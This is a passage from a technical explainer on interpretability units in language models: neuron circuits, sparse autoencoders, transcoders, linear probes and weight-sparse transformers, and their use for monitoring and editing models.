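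The researchers chose both the neurons and the size of each push, so the example shows that meaningful clusters exist but not how much of the computation they account for. The clusters don't explain the roles of the other 234 neurons that passed the threshold. The researchers had already excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuit for every dataset and seemed to carry no information about any particular task.

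In a more systematic test, Arora and colleagues steered one neuron in layer 23 from the "say a capital" cluster. This neuron responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. They scaled its activation from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their dataset. On most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

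That is strong evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent and important role, as neuron 892 does for " an" in GPT-2 Large. But changing the top prediction is easier than producing it. If "Austin" leads "Texas" by 1.5 logits, removing a neuron that contributes 2 to this difference reverses their order, even if other neurons contribute far more to both tokens. The neuron may determine which of two tokens ranks first when the rest of the model gives both high logits.

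### Sums of partial answers

The Texas example suggests how neurons could jointly produce an answer that no single neuron specifies. Some neurons promote capitals and others promote things in Texas, and "Austin" is both. If their contributions simply add up, "Austin" gets more support than "Sacramento" or "Houston".

Addition problems show the same possibility more clearly. Arora and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated one class of answers, such as those ending in 7, from the rest. For each of the ten last digits, they found a neuron that separated its class with an AUC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1, which is equally informative with the sign reversed. Other neurons' scores varied with the tens digit or with whether the sum was even. Arora and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues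 had already found these features in MLP neurons, and present their result as evidence that the features contribute to the answer.

Suppose that when a model computes 36 + 59, one neuron adds 2 to the logit of every answer ending in 5 and another adds 2 to the logit of every answer in the nineties. Among answers below 100, each neuron alone leaves ten tied for first place. Together they add 4 to the logit of the correct answer, 95, and at most 2 to any other. This disambiguation by addition needs no neuron specific to 95. *J* would be zero when measured on the logit of 95, because each neuron always adds 2, even though only the two neurons together determine the answer.

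So *J* should not be the only test of a joint code. A researcher should also check whether the model still ranks the right token first when only one of the neurons is left intact. The attribution scores for addition don't show this, because they measure each neuron's separate contribution to a working model.

### Neurons for rare tokens

Some groups might serve a broad class of tokens instead of one task. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for neurons that have an unusually large effect on rare tokens. They replaced one neuron at a time in the last MLP layer with its average activation and measured how much the loss changed:

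$$\Delta\text{loss}(i)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|L_{\text{intact}}-L_{\text{without }i}\big|$$

The loss *L* is the negative log probability of the token that actually follows, and the average covers 25,088 tokens of web text, filtered by rarity. Because of the absolute value, a neuron scores high whether it improves or worsens the model's predictions of rare tokens. A neuron that improves some predictions and worsens others can also score high, even if its average effect is zero.

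When the researchers ranked the neurons by this score, most of the influential ones followed a power law, meaning that the score fell in proportion to a fixed power of the rank. A few at the top, which the researchers call a plateau, had more influence than the power law predicted. At the bottom, influence fell much faster. In one model, 1.7% of the neurons were in the plateau, about 11% followed the power law and 87.4% were in the bottom group. The plateau wasn't there at the start of training and grew gradually.

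Liu, Wang and Li repeated the analysis on Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes in a second paper, *Distributed Specialization* (2025). They defined rare tokens more strictly, as those below the 15th percentile of frequency but above a cut-off that excludes the very rarest. The plateau again contained around 1% of the neurons, and they found no plateau when they measured the effect on common tokens. This suggests that a small set of neurons specialises in rare tokens, although the evidence comes only from the last layer.

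The paper also claims, as its title indicates, that these neurons are coordinated in their activity yet scattered through the layer. To measure coordination, the researchers counted the independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in a group's activations, then divided by the number of neurons. A lower ratio means more coordination. The ratio was between 0.72 and 0.81 for plateau neurons and between 0.82 and 0.90 for random ones. If the neurons all rose and fell together, a single direction would be enough, so the plateau neurons are coordinated, but only slightly.

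Correlations in the appendix to *Emergent Specialization* support the same conclusion. In groups of 50 neurons that either boost or suppress rare tokens, the average pairwise correlation ranged from 0.004 to 0.052, and in GPT-2 Large it was no higher than among random neurons. Even so, if 50 neurons with equal variance had an average correlation of 0.05, the variance of their sum would be about 3.5 times what it would be if they were independent.

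"Scattered" needs some interpretation, because neurons within an MLP layer can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the model's output. Liu and colleagues tested whether the plateau neurons form separate clusters according to how much information their activations share. Their clustering score was between 0.27 and 0.39 for plateau neurons and between 0.15 and 0.19 for random ones. Plateau neurons scored higher in all five models, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, and the researchers concluded that the neurons don't form distinct modules. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because all five differences were in the same direction, which may even be a sign of some clustering.

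They also found no single attention head with a special role in activating the group. Ablating the head with the most influence on these neurons changed their activity about as much as ablating a random head, while ablating all the heads in a layer reduced their activity by 45–50%.

Neither paper reports ablating the plateau neurons together. This gap matters less in the last layer than it would elsewhere, because only the normalisation comes afterwards. Unless the ablation changes *s* noticeably, the neurons' effects on a logit add up, and *J* is close to zero. Their combined effect on a given rare token then depends on which of them are active at that moment and whether they push its logit in the same direction. A high individual score shows neither, so the group's influence could be much smaller than the sum of the scores suggests.

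### How stable a group is

A group of neurons found on one set of sentences may not be the group the model uses on the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, with five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the neurons that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

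The neurons in the circuit varied greatly between examples. The task's circuit typically covered about 4% of an example's circuit, with both RelP and a version of integrated gradients. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 229,376 neurons, each example's circuit is the top 10%, or nearly 23,000 neurons, so 4% of it would be around 900. Coverage was also low when the researchers took more or fewer than the top 10%. When they used attention heads and whole MLP layers as units instead of neurons, the task's circuit covered 78% or 89% of an example's circuit, depending on the attribution method.

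Yet ablating the few recurring neurons reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, by about half of the original accuracy. The neurons were also fairly specific to their task. Accuracy fell by 27 to 29 percentage points more when the researchers ablated a task's own neurons than when they ablated another task's. For heads and whole layers, the gap was only 1 to 5 points, because the circuits for every task contained largely the same MLP layers.

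Indirect object identification was an exception. In this task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Ablating the neurons for this task didn't affect accuracy. Self-repair could be the reason, since researchers first discovered it on this task. But an earlier study traced the behaviour in GPT-2 Small to attention heads, so MLP neurons may matter less here.

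Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those for the 200 neurons that handle verb agreement so well. The agreement sentences follow four fixed patterns, and Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their average scores over many sentences, which favours neurons that work on all of them. Science questions vary much more, and should require different knowledge. "-ing" tokens also follow many kinds of context, so the neurons that promote "swimming" after "went" may differ from those that promote "during" at the start of a sentence. A fixed group of 32 would then include some neurons that matter in each context and others that don't.

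Li and Subramani tried SAE features only in Gemma 2 2B, where the results were much like those for neurons. Feature circuits were slightly more consistent across examples than neuron circuits and about equally specific to their tasks.

The choice of attribution method strongly affected which neurons were included in a circuit. For the same task and model, the circuits from RelP and from integrated gradients shared on average only 16% of their combined neurons. Both methods found neurons whose removal hurts performance on the task, so a group that passes an ablation test may not be unique, and neither may a group selected by a probe. A researcher who claims that a model uses a particular group to predict "-ing" tokens should therefore repeat the search with another method and ablate the neurons that both searches find.

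## What superposition implies for the choice of unit

A search for the neurons behind a prediction can return different groups depending on the method and the text. One possible reason is that neurons are the wrong units to search for. If features share neurons, conclusions about a single neuron can be wrong in several ways.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a description that mentions only citations would be incomplete. The model represents Arabic script in a pattern that involves many neurons, and no single neuron seemed to be devoted to it. Among the 20 texts that most strongly activated each neuron, the researchers found Arabic in just one text for one neuron. The neuron that follows the Arabic pattern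 most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Deleting that neuron to make the model forget Arabic would probably also impair its handling of Russian and Korean, and leave much of the Arabic pattern intact.

Descriptions of neurons also tend to cover only the inputs that activate them most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out in an image classifier. They set each channel (the equivalent of a neuron) to zero in turn and recorded how the predictions changed on 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that most activated a channel accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of the images accounted for 31%. One channel responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each channel as a weighted sum of several concepts.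 The proportions may differ in language models.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An alternative is to learn the units from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, taken from a list that is usually much longer than the number of neurons. If *x* holds the activations of an MLP layer at one token, the SAE computes

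$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d$$

The first formula is the encoder, which turns the activations into a list of numbers *f*, the latents. The second is the decoder. It multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of $W_d$, and adds up the results to get $\hat x$, a reconstruction of the activations. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active latents, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Many papers call the latents "features", but a latent may not match any property that the model represents, so it helps to use separate words for the two.

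A latent amounts to a precise proposal for reading neurons jointly, because its direction gives the proportion in which each neuron takes part. If latent *i* has the value $f_i$ and its direction has the entry $d_{iu}$ for neuron *u*, the latent's direct effect on the logit of token *t*, before the final normalisation, is

$$\Delta z_t=f_i\sum_u d_{iu}\,(w_u\cdot u_t)$$

This is a weighted sum of the neurons' own logit effects.

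Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, which occur one at a time with strength 1. The first feature gives the activations (1, 0), the second (0, 1) and the third (0.6, 0.8). An SAE with these three directions in its decoder can recover the features with the encoder

$$f_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-\tfrac34x_2),\quad f_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-\tfrac43x_1),\quad f_3=\text{ReLU}(2.5x_1+2.5x_2-2.5)$$

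For the activations (0.6, 0.8), the latents are (0, 0, 1) and the reconstruction is exact. The latents (0.6, 0.8, 0) would reconstruct the activations equally well, but they sum to 1.4 instead of 1. With *λ* = 0.1, the penalty is 0.14 instead of 0.10, so training favours the single latent. When the first two features occur together, the activations are (1, 1), but the latents are (0.25, 0, 2.5), which give an inaccurate reconstruction of (1.75, 2).

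The penalty also makes the latents too small. Lowering $f_3$ from 1 to 0.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Some newer designs, such as TopK SAEs, have no penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the layer's activations. Researchers connect transcoder latents across layers to trace how a prediction arises.

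### The evidence for learned directions

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model and mostly studied one with 4,096 latents. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is highly active. The latent's direction gives 27 neurons a weight with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three weights largest in magnitude are negative.

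The latent raises the logits of Arabic tokens, and setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting them. The SAE's training used no information about effects on the output, so this match is good evidence that the model uses the direction. A second model trained from a different random seed had a very similar latent, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

To see whether this was typical, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered the whole range of activations, and a score above 8 meant a unit was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. In another test, a language model read a description of each unit and predicted which tokens the unit promotes. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

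A common measure of how much an SAE captures is the loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H-H_0}$$

*H* is the intact model's loss, $H_0$ is its loss when the layer's activations are set to zero, and $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. If *H* is 3.00, $H_0$ is 4.00 and $H^*$ is 3.21, the SAE recovers 79%, the same figure Bricken and colleagues report for their main SAE. A larger SAE, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. The measure can overstate the reconstruction's quality, since zeroing a whole layer may raise the loss so much that even a crude reconstruction scores well.

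### Splitting, absorption and unstable latents

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can affect a model's predictions more than its size suggests. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) replaced activations in the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B with an SAE's reconstructions. This changed the model's predictions three times as much as random errors of the same size did, in line with an earlier finding by Wes Gurnee.

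The latents an SAE learns also depend on how many the researcher gives it. An SAE with more latents often divides a broad feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. One of the larger SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained had over a hundred latents that mainly respond to the word "the", each in a different kind of context.

Absorption is a less obvious problem. Suppose the activations for any mammal contain a direction *m*, and those for a pig also contain a perpendicular direction *p*, both with strength 1. Separate latents for "mammal" and "pig" would both be active on pigs, and their activations would sum to 2. If the pig latent instead points halfway between *m* and *p*, it can reconstruct both with an activation of 1.41 while the mammal latent stays at zero. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "mammal" latent that is active on all mammals except pigs.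 A researcher who used it to find mentions of mammals would miss the pigs without any warning.

SAEs that reconstruct better do not necessarily provide better units. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to describe, but for most designs it also increased absorption and made it harder to isolate a concept in a few latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow latents together in nested sets, largely avoided these problems. In Gemma-2-2B they did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, although their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of some other designs.

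An SAE's latents reflect its training text as well as the model. To separate the two influences, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of their model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. The richer latents of the original SAE therefore depend on what the model learned. Training the SAE on more text made its latents sharper and easier to interpret, in the researchers' judgement. On the measures in SAEBench, most of the improvement came within the first 50 million of 500 million training tokens, though small numerical gains can correspond to larger differences in quality.

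Another weakness is that training the same kind of dictionary twice gives different results. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as stable if the other transcoder had a latent with similar encoder and decoder directions. In transcoders with 32,000 latents, 9,800 were stable, but in those with a million, only 22,000 were. If latents were the model's own units, many more of them should recur.

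### Neurons inside transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, at every size except the largest, more than half of the stable latents were close copies of single neurons. They call these latents neuron features, meaning that a latent's encoder and decoder directions both closely match the weights of one neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features accounted for 58% of latent activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. The share of latents that are neuron features also rose with model size, but they attribute this to the larger models having more neurons while the transcoders stay the same size. Neuron features were much rarer in the early layers.

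The researchers tested whether the other latents reflect the MLP's computation by comparing Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone scored about the same, while the remaining latents scored only 0.05.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only an MLP's most active neurons on each token, usually a few dozen, and followed them with a trained linear correction. This reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones. Part of this advantage may come from the correction, which they trained to preserve the predictions as well as the output. Researchers usually train transcoders only to match the output.

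These results and the circuits of about 200 neurons for verb agreement support the view that neurons are adequate units if researchers choose them well. They are consistent with the finding that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly account for little of its total effect. A few neurons may produce most of the output on each token, even if each has much of its effect at moderate activations on a wide range of text.

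Learned directions still do better than single neurons in some cases. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test on two-word phrases, the text that most activated the best latent contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the text that most activated the best neuron almost never did. In another example, translating the Russian word for "red" activated three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons into a clean signal for the colour.

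Neurons also look most interpretable at their highest activations, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found them about as interpretable as transcoder latents. Over the full range of activations, neurons were clearly less interpretable than latents. This helps to explain why the ratings by Bricken and colleagues, which covered the full range, favoured latents so strongly. The model Bricken and colleagues studied also had only 512 neurons, so its features probably had to share neurons more than those of a larger model.

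### Training a direction for a known target

A researcher who already knows what feature she is looking for can train a linear probe on labelled examples to find a direction for it, using all of a layer's activations. This requires neither interpretable neurons nor an SAE.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation score, first from five standard methods, including logistic regression on the full residual stream vector, and then from those five plus probes that use 16 or 128 SAE latents. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

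Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement when the training set was reduced to as few as two examples, the classes were unequal, or some examples had the wrong label. They tested these conditions because SAEs might be more useful when data are poor, since a short list of meaningful units makes a probe less able to fit chance patterns.

They also often did worse when the test text differed from the training text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A reasonable-looking description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't include this limit.

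An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It used each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a text, instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the standard methods 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the share fell to 8.7% once the standard methods could also combine information from all the tokens, so the apparent advantage came largely from a weak baseline.

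The choice of baseline can also favor learned latents. All the SAEs in SAEBench beat probes on single coordinates of the residual stream, but the residual stream has no privileged basis. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used MLP neurons as the baseline on the same 113 tasks, the neurons matched or beat the latents of all eight transcoders they tried.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that SAEs aren't mainly meant for probing known targets. An SAE learns its directions without labels, so it can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. Its latents can also help explain why a probe succeeds. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent that distinguished the two fairly well responded mostly to punctuation, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same flaw in the dataset by checking which tokens most activated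 an ordinary probe, but a single probe doesn't separate several reasons for its success as easily as a set of latents can.

### Training sparse models

Another approach is to change the model so that its neurons are easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues concluded that allowing only a few neurons to be active at once isn't enough. They give the example of a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally common features, and each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty when that feature is present and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens. Its average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to the first two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2\approx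 0.69$. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even though there are no other neurons to interfere with it.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the connections sparse instead. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

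The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models with the same overall loss. Performance fell sharply when they removed the small circuit and kept the rest of the model.

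One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model uses two neurons, one that detects quotation marks and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The whole circuit has nine connections.

A circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and lead to errors. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

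These models are still tiny, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though less so than in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* adds that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary Pythia model.

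To make the method useful for existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with simple maps between its activations and those of an ordinary model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and mapped the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on colons in code had a weaker effect, so the evidence is still preliminary.

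### Interactions between features

SAEs, probes and transcoders all describe activations as sums of directions. Claflin argues that this description leaves out how features combine. "Surprise" suggests joy with "birthday" but anxiety with "diagnosis", so the combination may need its own representation.

To look for such interactions, Claflin used an SAE's latents to predict the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The prediction had a linear part and a part based on products of pairs of latents:

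$$\sum_i w_i f_i+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{i<j}(v_i\odot v_j)\,f_if_j$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The product $f_if_j$ is nonzero only when both latents are active, so the second part can represent something specific to the combination.

Together the two parts reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but the linear part contributed 95.5% of the correction. When Claflin trained everything at once, the error fell by 41%. The distortion of the model's predictions fell by 52%, and the linear part alone reduced it by 51%. These results only weakly support a separate code for interactions. A linear correction based on the same latents could be merged into the SAE's decoder, so most of the gain may only show that the original SAE could have been better. Claflin acknowledges that much larger SAEs might learn some of these combinations.

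Claflin also found a unit in the nonlinear part whose effect on the output depended on both the formality and the emotion of the text. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but Claflin had picked this unit from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the experimental conditions. The study covers one layer of one model, so the result needs to be repeated.

Zhang and McCoy raise the related objection that a set of latents may reconstruct activations well but miss how they are organised. If a model represented the sequence 2, 1, 7 as a sum of one vector for each number, it couldn't distinguish this sequence from 2, 7, 1. It could if the sum used a separate direction for each number in each position, but a list of unrelated directions wouldn't show that "7 in second place" and "7 in third place" involve the same number.

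### Monitoring a model

The right unit depends on the task. To detect a known property, such as a request for help with a weapon, the best starting point on current evidence is a probe on a layer's full activation vector, because it takes little compute to train and SAE latents haven't consistently done better. Its main weakness is that it may fail on text unlike its training data, so researchers should test it on other languages, formats and topics. Latents or neurons can then help show whether the probe relies on something irrelevant, such as punctuation.

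A probe can only find properties that someone has labelled. To find others, researchers can collect the texts that activate each latent or neuron and look for something unexpected. They should treat each resulting description as a hypothesis and check it over the full range of activations. They should be more cautious about a latent that appears in only one of several training runs. Failing to find a latent for deception would be poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it, just as the lack of an Arabic neuron was poor evidence that Arabic wasn't represented.

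In the later layers, neurons are a good first choice for explaining a single prediction because they require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. In early layers, where the model joins tokens into phrases, learned directions are more likely to give clean units. Either way, researchers have to confirm the explanation by changing activations in the original model, because a transcoder can reach a similar output by different steps.

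### Editing a model

Editing requires more precision than monitoring, because an edit has to remove one feature and leave the others alone. In the layer with two neurons and three features, suppose a researcher tries to remove the third feature, which gives the activations (0.6, 0.8), by setting the second neuron to zero. The result is (0.6, 0), which looks like a weaker version of the first feature. The same edit also erases the second feature, (0, 1).

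She could instead remove everything along the third feature's direction. This erases the third feature but turns the second one into (−0.48, 0.36). She could do better by using the SAE to subtract the third latent's contribution only when that latent is active. This gives (0, 0) for the third feature and leaves the other two unchanged. It works here only because the SAE is perfect and the features never occur together.

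With real SAEs, it matters whether the goal is to steer the model or to erase a concept. Karvonen and colleagues point out that pushing a few latents hard can change a model's behaviour even if many others represent the same concept. Setting latents to zero removes the concept only if the researcher has found all the latents that represent it. One of their tests starts with a classifier that is meant to recognise people's professions but also relies on gender. They set a small number of gender latents, typically 20, to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. In another test, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

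Practical edits have had mixed results. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study in which SAE latents worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled data were scarce. They also cite a study in which latents worked less well than other methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons, and another in which latents separated facts about geography less well than neurons did.

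A researcher who wants to stop a model from predicting "-ing" verbs should therefore compare several edits, including one along a supervised direction. She should measure how much each edit lowers the probability of words such as "swimming", and whether it leaves the probabilities of the non-verbs "during" and "nothing" unchanged. She also has to check the final output, because later layers may restore part of what the edit removed.
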